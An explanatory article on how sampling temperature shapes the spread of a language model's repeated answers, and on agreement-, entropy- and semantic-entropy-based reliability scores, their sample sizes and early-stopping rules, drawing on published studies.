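# Sampling one language model repeatedly at different temperatures, and what the spread says about answer reliability

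## What temperature does and why repeated runs differ

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At most settings, chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers ask a question many times and use how often the answers agree as a sign of how far to trust them. This test needs no answer key or access to the model's internals, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text. How well agreement indicates reliability depends on where the variation in answers comes from. The temperature is the number that controls this variation.

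### From raw scores to a token

At each step the model computes a raw score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard form of the conversion, p = softmax(z/T), where z is the list of raw scores and T is the temperature. Written out for a single token i, it is

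$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with raw scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature T changes the odds between tokens but keeps their ranking the same. The odds between two tokens equal e^(d/T), where d is the difference in their scores. If the top token's score is 1 higher than the runner-up's, it is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2.

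At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, commercial systems can return different text across runs because of the hardware, not the sampling. Many systems also apply top-p truncation, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Small differences at one step add up over a long answer. If the toy scores came up ten times in a row, the chance of never drawing the weakest token would be about 85% at T = 0.5, 39% at T = 1 and 13% at T = 2. A real answer may run to thousands of tokens, but at most steps one candidate is so far ahead that the temperature hardly matters.

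Users of the newest commercial models often cannot change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values produce an error. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on the same forum, another user's table lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. Users can still ask these models the same question repeatedly at the provider's fixed setting, but experiments that vary T need models that let users set it, which in practice often means smaller ones with downloadable weights.

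### How one token changes an answer

A run is one complete output sampled from the model for a given prompt, including any reasoning or actions that come before the final answer. Two runs on the same prompt may differ only in wording, or they may diverge early and reach different final answers.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example from PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The greedy run subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled run subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another worked out that the second stop was at mile 45, then subtracted 20. Both sampled runs got the correct answer, 25. The greedy run left out the second stop and did not correct the mistake in its later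 steps.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for such turning points in text from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They began with one greedy run. At each token, they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten of them), let the model finish the text 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. Weighting those answers by the probability of reaching them shows which final answers were still possible at each position in the text.

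For one question that required several facts in sequence, the most likely final answer at the start was the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the 34th token, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and it wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, almost every continuation gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Confidence in the final answer rose from roughly 40% at the first token to close to 100% at the last. The probability the model gives to its closing words is therefore a poor guide to reliability, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. Asking the question again from the start can produce a different early choice.

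Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions in each of seven tasks. They found abrupt changes of this kind in 63% of the questions on joining the last letters of names, 43% of those from a broad multiple-choice exam and 27% of those from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They found none in a task about tracking coin flips. The samples are small because the procedure uses about a million tokens per question. Some of the changes occurred at content words, as one would expect, but others occurred at an opening bracket.

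Evidence from newer models consists mostly of examples. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) examines a response in which a model judged whether two accounting values meant the same thing. Three tokens largely determined the outcome, including the choice between "2024" and "2023". The model was nearly certain at the other positions, which had little effect. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) presents a method for starting new branches in the middle of a run. On a set of competition maths problems, 83% of the branch points fell inside or just after a key reasoning step. That figure describes where the method branched, so it is weaker evidence that those tokens decide the answer.

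*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) has three GSM8K cases that look much like Henry's. In each, a small Llama model's top-ranked token at one point was a very common one, such as a comma or "The", and the text that followed left out part of the problem, such as a birthday party host who also had to be counted. The token that led to the right answer already ranked second or third. The researchers reached it by reducing the model's bias toward frequent tokens, and they present the cases only as illustrations. Sampling at a temperature above zero would also pick a second-ranked token some of the time, which is one reason a batch of runs can contain a right answer that the greedy run misses.

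All this makes it useful to speak of the answer distribution: the probability of each final answer, summed over all runs that end in it, for one model, prompt and temperature. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer a,

$$P_T(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ ends in } a} \; \prod_t p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y is a run and the product multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The reasoning drops out, and only the place where each run arrives counts. Spread means how far the final answers of repeated runs differ from one another. Agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer, and many papers call this score self-consistency. It is the simplest measure of spread, though there are others, some of which first group answers that mean the same thing.

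Henry's problem, with invented probabilities, shows how greedy decoding can miss the most common sampled answer. Suppose that at T = 1 a run starts down the careless line with probability 0.55, and that 60% of such runs end in 40 while the rest end in various other numbers. The remaining runs, with probability 0.45, start carefully and all end in 25, the correct answer. Greedy decoding picks the more likely start and then the more likely continuation, so it answers 40. But sampling gives 40 with probability only 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, compared with 0.45 for 25.

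We can only estimate the answer distribution from repeated runs, and a batch of 20 gives a rough estimate. If the true probability of the answer 25 were 0.45, that answer would appear between 7 and 11 times in about three batches out of four.

### Why agreement might indicate a right answer

The method rests on the intuition that repeated runs should agree more often when a model can solve a problem than when it can't. Wang and colleagues built a procedure on this idea in 2022. They prompted a model to reason in steps, sampled 40 runs at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. This is called majority voting, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. On GSM8K, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Those scores are now outdated, but most later work still builds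 on the procedure.

Two other results matter more here than the gain in accuracy. Agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, so Wang and colleagues suggested that low agreement could flag uncertain answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that run, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same with weighting (74.1%) as without it (74.4%), because the runs had such similar probabilities. The useful information was in how often the runs reached the same answer.

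The intuition depends on the assumption that errors scatter. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that faulty reasoning can lead to any answer, so two faulty runs will seldom reach the same one. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) say much the same in *Certainty robustness*, where they write that independent attempts converge on a correct answer if the model can find it, while incorrect answers are "more random".

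The assumption that errors rarely coincide is plausible for arithmetic, where many different mistakes can lead to many different wrong numbers. It is much less plausible when there are few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all errors coincide. A model that chose yes or no with equal probability would still reach an agreement of 0.8 or more in 37.5% of batches of five runs. The assumption also fails when errors share a cause, such as a false belief that the model picked up in training. In the worst case, agreement is perfect because the model gives the same wrong answer in every run.

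Agreement between runs is also a weaker guide on hard questions. Wu and colleagues measured a related signal, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, in runs of the small model Qwen3-4B on competition maths. On an easy problem, correct runs showed clearly less uncertainty than incorrect ones. On a problem that the model got right in only 2 of 1,024 runs, the correct runs did not reliably stand out. A vote would also have failed on that problem unless almost every wrong run had given a different answer. At best, the runs in such a case will disagree enough to show the user that the answer is unreliable.

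A shared final answer also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is correct. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a sampled run correctly answered that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but it based that answer on slightly inaccurate population figures.

### How to grade a confidence score

Any score of this kind needs checking against questions with known answers, and the literature mainly uses two measures to do this. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch,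 with zero being perfect. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked GPT-4 to reason through GSM8K problems and state its confidence. It was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence every time. The calibration error was only 0.064, but because every answer had the same score, nobody could use the scores to pick out the wrong ones. Conversely, a score that gave 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly miscalibrated.

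Xiong and colleagues were among the first to test agreement as a confidence score for models that outsiders can only query. The models they tested are now old, and the benefit varied widely by dataset. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, barely above chance, while agreement across five runs reached 0.927. The average over five datasets rose from 0.564 to 0.730, but most of the gain came from a few datasets. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, AUROC rose only from 0.598 to 0.608, and on professional law agreement reached only 0.656. This contrast would be expected if wrong answers scatter in arithmetic but coincide on yes-or-no questions, although the datasets also differ in the knowledge they require.

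A third measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. It does not provide a way to identify a correct answer among them.

The right way to evaluate the score depends on how it will be used. An editor with 500 answers and time to check 50 only needs to know which answers to trust less than the others, so the score only has to rank them well, which AUROC measures. A reader with a single answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. An agreement of 0.9 helps with that only if answers with an agreement of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

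Whether to act on an answer also depends on the stakes. If acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting has a positive expected value when the probability of being right exceeds L/(G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, this threshold is 0.9. If agreement is 0.9 but such answers are right only 75% of the time, acting at these stakes loses 1.5G on average. A score that ranks answers well but is poorly calibrated can still guide the decision, once someone has measured on similar questions what share of the answers above each cut-off is right.

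## Turning a set of answers into a reliability score

Scoring one question takes four steps: sampling K runs on the same prompt, extracting the final answer from each, grouping equivalent answers, and reducing the group sizes to a single number. The last step is simple arithmetic. Deciding which answers count as equivalent and how many runs to sample is harder.

For maths and multiple-choice questions, a short program can extract the answers. It takes whatever follows "The answer is", strips spaces and currency signs, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The program also needs a rule for runs that end without a usable answer. Suppose four of ten runs break off and the other six agree. Agreement is 1.0 if the program ignores the broken runs and 0.6 if it includes them in the total. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) does something close to the second. A run without a valid answer uses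 up part of the budget but isn't counted as a vote.

### Four scores from one set of counts

Say that ten runs on Henry's bike-trip problem answer 25 six times, 40 three times and 35 once. Agreement is the largest share, 0.6. The gap is the largest share minus the second largest, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The number of groups is 3. Entropy uses all the shares at once:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

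Entropy uses natural logarithms here, so its unit is the nat. It is 0 when all ten answers match and ln 10, about 2.30, when all ten differ. Entropy rises as the answers spread out, while agreement and the gap fall.

To get a score that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with consistency, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, divide the entropy by ln m, where m is the number of distinct answers, and subtract the result from 1. The example then scores 0.18. (When every run agrees, the formula divides zero by zero, and the software has to set the score to 1 by hand.)

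The scores can disagree about which question looks safer. Here are three ways for ten runs to split with the same agreement:

| Split | Agreement | Entropy (nats) | Rescaled entropy | Gap | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 6/3/1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 6/1/1/1/1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 5 |

The 6/4 split is the most certain of the three by plain entropy, because only two answers share the votes, but the least certain by the gap, because the runner-up is close behind. Rescaling the entropy reverses the order of the three, so two papers that both report "entropy" may rank the same questions in opposite ways. The gap is useful to someone worried that the runner-up is really the model's most probable answer. Plain entropy responds more to scattered answers, which may be a sign of guessing.

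### Grouping free text by meaning

Equivalent answers must be grouped before they are counted, because in free text they rarely have the same wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33. They named the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the method into the form most people now use in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

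The method groups answers by two-way entailment, treating two answers as the same in meaning if each one, read with the question, implies the other. The question is needed because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing about capitals. A second model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this task, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a prompt asking whether one answer entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. The algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. If entailment holds both ways, the answer joins that group. If no group fits, it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, and usually far fewer.

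Next comes the probability of each meaning c, which is the sum over all the sentences s that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every sentence a model might write, so the sum covers only the sampled ones. Long sentences also have tiny probabilities, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To compensate, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability per token, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. The adjusted figures are no longer true probabilities, so the method divides each group's total by the sum over all groups before taking the entropy.

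For example, suppose two sampled sentences name Paris, with adjusted probabilities 0.20 and 0.10, and one names Rome, with 0.05. The groups total 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing each total by their sum, 0.35, gives 0.86 and 0.14, so the semantic entropy is 0.41 nats.

The discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the runs. In the Paris and Rome case, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. For groups of six, three and one, it is 0.90, as before. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the full version. Anyone who can only send and receive text has to use the discrete version.

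Code written from the 2023 paper can give different scores from code written from the 2024 paper. The 2023 estimator averages the groups' negative log-probabilities with equal weight, while the 2024 estimator weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 estimator gives 1.20 and the 2024 estimator gives 0.33.

The number of groups alone helps predict whether an answer is right. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an outdated Meta model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's answers fell into 1.89 groups on average when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting groups gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The difference was larger on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, with 0.66 for counting groups and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

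### Where the grouping breaks

Grouping errors change the score directly. In the 6/3/1 split, if the entailment model wrongly merges the three with the six, agreement rises to 0.9 and the gap to 0.8. If it wrongly splits the six into two threes, agreement drops to 0.3 and the gap to zero. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found the entailment judgements right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Those rates are good for one comparison, but grouping ten answers takes many. The algorithm also compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, so an unusual first member can cause every later answer to be wrongly included or excluded.

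An entailment judgement can be logically right but unhelpful. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the two-way entailment test put them in separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking, which the algorithm has no information about.

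Long answers are even harder to group by meaning. Two biographies of the same person may share eight claims and differ on two, so neither implies the other, and a batch of ten can end up as ten groups of one. Regenerating a single sentence doesn't solve the problem, because one attempt may describe the person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues instead split each biography into separate factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those three plus the original claim, and averaged across the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this did better than asking the model whether each claim was true. However, splitting the biography and writing the questions can both introduce errors.

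### Which score to use

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of agreement, rescaled entropy and the gap. They sampled 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.4, on nine datasets covering maths word problems, planning, family relationships and questions that need several facts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI has since withdrawn one of them, Codex.

The yardstick was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 earns 0.25. This selection from their results includes the best competing method they tried on each model, such as asking the model for its confidence or reading it off the token probabilities:

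| Model | Agreement | Rescaled entropy | Gap | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |

Of the three scores, agreement did best on Codex and most of the open models, while entropy and the gap did slightly better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap as a default because it was always the best or close to it. For most of these models, though, using any of the three instead of a competing method mattered much more than which one was used.

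The Brier score treats each number as the probability that an answer is correct, but a gap of 0.3 was never meant as a 30% chance of being correct. Since the gap can't exceed agreement, it may get a better Brier score on some models only because agreement is consistently too high on them, which a simple recalibration would fix. These figures therefore don't show which score ranks answers best.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, divide the squared gap by the variance of a single run's contribution to it and call the result a signal-to-noise ratio. For the 6/3/1 split, it is 0.09/0.81, or 0.11. The ratio determines how many runs it takes to find the model's most probable answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems labelled by difficulty from 1 to 5, harder problems had systematically lower ratios, although the models had no access to the labels.

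### How far off ten runs can be

If an answer has true probability p, its share among K independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/K). For p = 0.6 and K = 10, that is 0.15, and about nine in ten batches of ten runs will show a share between 0.4 and 0.8. Forty runs reduce the standard error to 0.08, and a hundred reduce it to 0.05.

The gap between the top two answers' shares is noisier, because two counts vary and tend to move in opposite directions. For true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its standard error over ten runs is 0.28, nearly as large as the true gap of 0.3.

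Observed agreement also tends to be too high, because it is the share of whichever answer was most common in the batch. For a model split evenly between two answers, observed agreement averages 0.62 in batches of ten, so a single batch at 0.6 isn't enough to tell whether the model has a mild preference or none.

Small batches miss rare answers, so they also tend to underestimate entropy and make answers look more reliable than they are. An answer with probability 0.1 fails to appear in 35% of batches of ten. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) documents this shortfall for discrete semantic entropy at typical sample sizes, and proposes a correction based on an estimate of the total number of meanings. The correction is imperfect. On three questions put to the open model Gemma-3-12B, it gave an entropy about ten times the figure computed from token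 probabilities, even with 100 runs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead proposes sampling until the entropy estimate is as precise as the user requires.

More runs help, but with diminishing returns. Lyu and colleagues found that as few as three to five runs clearly improved the Brier score, and that runs beyond 15 to 20 improved it little further.

### Why close contests need so many runs

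Finding the model's most probable answer is a different problem from estimating how often the model gives it. The difficulty depends almost entirely on Δ, the difference in probability between the top answer and the runner-up. If a counter goes up by 1 each time a run gives the top answer and down by 1 each time it gives the runner-up, it rises by Δ per run on average, so after n runs it should be near nΔ. Random variation shifts the counter by roughly √n, so the lead is dependable only when nΔ is well above √n, which means n must be well above 1/Δ².

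Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded steps can stray from its average, makes this exact. The chance that the counter is at or below zero after n runs is at most

$$e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

Setting this equal to a tolerated error δ gives n = 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ². Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that this many runs are enough. They also prove a limit in the other direction: with 1/Δ² runs or fewer, there are cases in which the vote fails with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. At a tolerated error of 5%, the sufficient numbers are:

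| True gap | Runs that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 2,397 |

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan add up the risk from all k − 1 rival answers, which gives an error of at most (k − 1)e^(−nΔ²/2) and raises the second figure to 82 runs when there are three answers. These bounds are cautious. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a normal approximation suggests that about 28 runs would be enough. Ten runs are too few, because the most probable answer comes first outright in only 80% of ten-run batches and ties for first in another 8%.

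Huang and colleagues assume that the model's top answer is correct. Without that assumption, the same mathematics describes how fast the vote settles on that answer, whether or not it is correct. They also show that if a grader can reliably recognise a correct answer, one correct run is enough, so the number of runs needed grows only as 1/Δ.

The runs must also be independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) points out that separate runs on one prompt meet this condition, but runs that branch from a shared opening do not, and neither do runs pooled across many questions to support a claim about the model as a whole. If any two runs in a cluster have correlation ρ, then n of them give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The paper reports a ρ of 0.435 among Claude Haiku 4.5's runs on the same GSM8K question.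 Ten runs on one question then give about as much information about the model's overall consistency as two runs on different questions, so for that purpose it is better to add questions than runs.

### Stopping early

Nobody knows the gap between the most common answer and the runner-up in advance, so any fixed number of runs is too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. One alternative is to check after each run and stop once the most common answer's lead looks safe. Using an ordinary significance test for these checks raises the error rate, because each check is another chance for a lead that arose by luck to pass.

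Cordero-Encinar and Duncan avoid the problem with a test that works like a bet. The user starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ whenever a run gives the leading answer and by 1 − λ whenever it gives the rival, where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the leader is no more probable than the rival, the stake is not expected to grow, and by a theorem of Jean Ville from 1939 the chance that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. The user can therefore check the stake after every run and stop once it reaches 1/ε. For ε = 0.05 the target is 20, and with λ = 1/2, eight identical answers in a row are enough to reach it. A split of 6/3/1 raises the stake to only 1.7, even with the best λ.

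Their full rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, adjusts the bets as it goes and runs a second test of the leader against all the remaining answers combined. They estimate the expected number of runs as

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers. For 0.6 and 0.3 at ε = 0.05, that is about 60. In their test on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ε = 0.1, the rule used 74.9 runs on average out of a budget of 100, with no loss of accuracy. Out of a budget of 10 it used 9.7, so it saved almost nothing.

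The second test is a problem when a model's answers are scattered. If the leading answer has 30% of the probability, the runner-up has 10% and dozens of others share the remaining 60%, the leader is far ahead of every rival but will never beat the rest combined. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its rule compares one answer, chosen in advance, with its strongest rival, and separately puts an upper bound on the probability of any answer that hasn't yet appeared. The number of runs needed grows with 1/Δ² + 1/p, where p is the probability of the chosen answer. On emergency-room questions, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, the rule certified at least 98% of them after about 12 runs on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it needed about 234.

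Guarantees of this kind are mostly out of reach with a budget of about ten runs. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for two-answer questions no rule can avoid needing on the order of 1/Δ² runs. Its proposed rule can stop early, use the whole budget and vote, or decline to answer because the budget is too small. The version with proven error limits can't operate at the small budgets tested on language models, so the experiments use a looser version without proven limits. On GSM8K the looser version used 22.3% fewer runs than a fixed eight, but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. On the harder MATH set it declined about half, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct.

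A more modest aim is to stop once the remaining runs can't change the winner. With 16 runs planned, an answer with nine votes has already won. Li and Li show that stopping this way saves 28% to 30% of the 16 runs without changing any final answer. The saving can't exceed half, because even if every run agrees, it takes eight or nine votes to decide the winner. Stopping early also means agreement has to be calculated from the runs completed by then. *PETS*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead moves runs between questions, using a short warm-up stage to decide which questions get more.

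The added computation comes mainly from generating extra text. Ten runs use about ten times as many output tokens as one, so a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens per answer will write 50,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Grouping short answers adds little computation if a small entailment model does it, but checking a biography claim by claim adds much more. The test set above averaged seven claims per person, which means at least 21 more answers for each biography. Parallel runs take little longer than a single run, whereas a stopping rule that checks after every run has to wait for each to finish. Sampling in small batches and checking between them gives an answer sooner than checking after every run, but saves fewer runs.

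## How the choice of a single temperature changes the score

How often a model's sampled answers agree depends on the temperature as well as the question, so an answer can look reliable at one temperature and doubtful at another. The temperature can also change which answer the model gives most often.

### One strong path against three weak ones

Suppose only the first token of a run is random and it determines the rest. At T = 1, one first token has probability 0.4 and leads to answer A. Three others have probability 0.2 each and lead to answer B by different routes. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, or 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling.

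| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 | A | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | A | 0.57 |
| 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | B | 0.68 |

Low temperatures favour the answer with the single most probable path, and higher ones favour the answer with more paths. In this example, agreement falls as the temperature rises until the two answers tie, then climbs because B becomes the more common answer. If B is correct, as it might be when a maths problem can be solved in several ways, someone sampling at T = 0.25 would get the wrong answer with an agreement of 0.84.

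Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that an answer deserves confidence when many plausible lines of reasoning support it, and that sharpening the probabilities of whole runs therefore rewards the wrong thing. They sharpen the answer distribution instead. If m(a | x) is the share of answer a in that distribution at T = 1, their target is

$$p_\alpha(a \mid x) = \frac{m(a \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{a'} m(a' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

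With α = 2, B's share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. By contrast, squaring the probabilities of the four separate runs puts A ahead, and in this example that is the same as sampling at T = 0.5. As α grows, the most common answer's share approaches 1, so majority voting with unlimited runs is the limiting case.

When α is a whole number K, m(a | x)^K is the chance that K independent runs all end in the answer a. Two long programs almost never match character for character, so drawing runs in groups of K and keeping only the unanimous groups is impractical. The method instead generates K pieces of reasoning and then writes one shared answer. For each token of that answer, it multiplies the probabilities that the token has after each piece of reasoning, rescales the results, and samples. A token therefore needs some support from all K. This is an approximation because it ignores how choosing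 one token affects the chances of agreement later in the answer.

On the MATH-500 competition problems, a single run of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 80.6% of the time. Sharpening whole runs lowered that to 76.2%, sharpening answers raised it to about 90%, and a majority vote over 32 runs raised it to 92.0%. Voting helps little in programming, where correct solutions rarely look alike. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 29.6% with one run, 30.9% with a vote and about 34.5% with answer sharpening.

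These results fit the path-counting argument, though sharpening whole runs did help Qwen3-4B on an easier programming test. Some of the gain from pooling runs probably arises because at least a few of 32 attempts are likely to finish within the length limit. Doubling that limit to 8,192 tokens raised Qwen3-4B's single-run accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.1% to 70.9%, which suggests that many failures at the shorter limit were unfinished runs.

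### Hidden alternatives and added errors

A low temperature can raise a reliability score based on agreement between samples, because it seldom produces alternatives that have substantial probability under the model. A high temperature can lower the score by adding mistakes that the model would otherwise hardly ever make.

For the first effect, take two questions that each come down to a choice between two tokens. At T = 1 the model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.9 on the first question and 0.7 on the second. The last two columns give the chance that ten runs will all return it:

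| Temperature | Share, first question | Share, second question | Ten of ten, first question | Ten of ten, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 88% | 19% |
| 0.1 | >0.99 | >0.99 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The first question keeps the larger share at every temperature, so with unlimited runs it would always rank higher. With ten runs at T = 0.1, both questions almost always get an agreement score of 1.0, so the score can't separate them. As the temperature falls, calibration suffers before the ranking does. If 0.9 and 0.7 were accurate probabilities of being right, the shares at T = 0.5 overstate both.

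The second effect comes from the size of the vocabulary. At a given step, tens of thousands of tokens would make no sense, and although each is very unlikely, their combined probability can be large. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) simulate this in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* with ten suitable tokens that have raw scores around 0 and 30,000 unsuitable ones that have scores of −10. If all ten suitable tokens score exactly 0, the chance of drawing an unsuitable one is 0.2% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5.

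One bad token also makes another more likely. In the simulation, each unsuitable token raises the error probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so three in a row take it from 12% to 23%, 40% and then 64%. A suitable token lowers it again, though never below its starting value. Du and colleagues found signs of the same process in real models. The model's uncertainty at a high temperature stayed low when they held the text fixed to the greedy run, but rose sharply when they let the model write its own text at that temperature. The flatter probabilities alone didn't explain the rise, so the text already written must have contributed. Top-p truncation removes much of this risk.

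*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which researchers took factual questions that each model had already answered correctly and asked each one ten more times at every temperature. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and dataset, and small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. Because the test included only questions first answered correctly, it could reveal new errors but not wrong answers that a higher temperature would have corrected. Errors caused by a higher temperature also make the score a weaker warning of unreliable answers, because they lower agreement even on questions that the model can answer correctly.

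### What experiments on temperature found

The two effects suggest that a middle temperature should work best, and an early experiment found this. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature at which OPT models answered TriviaQA questions. Higher temperatures made the sampled answers more diverse but less often correct. AUROC peaked at T = 0.5 for both semantic entropy and an entropy measure that doesn't group answers by meaning. OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect the same peak in a current chat model.

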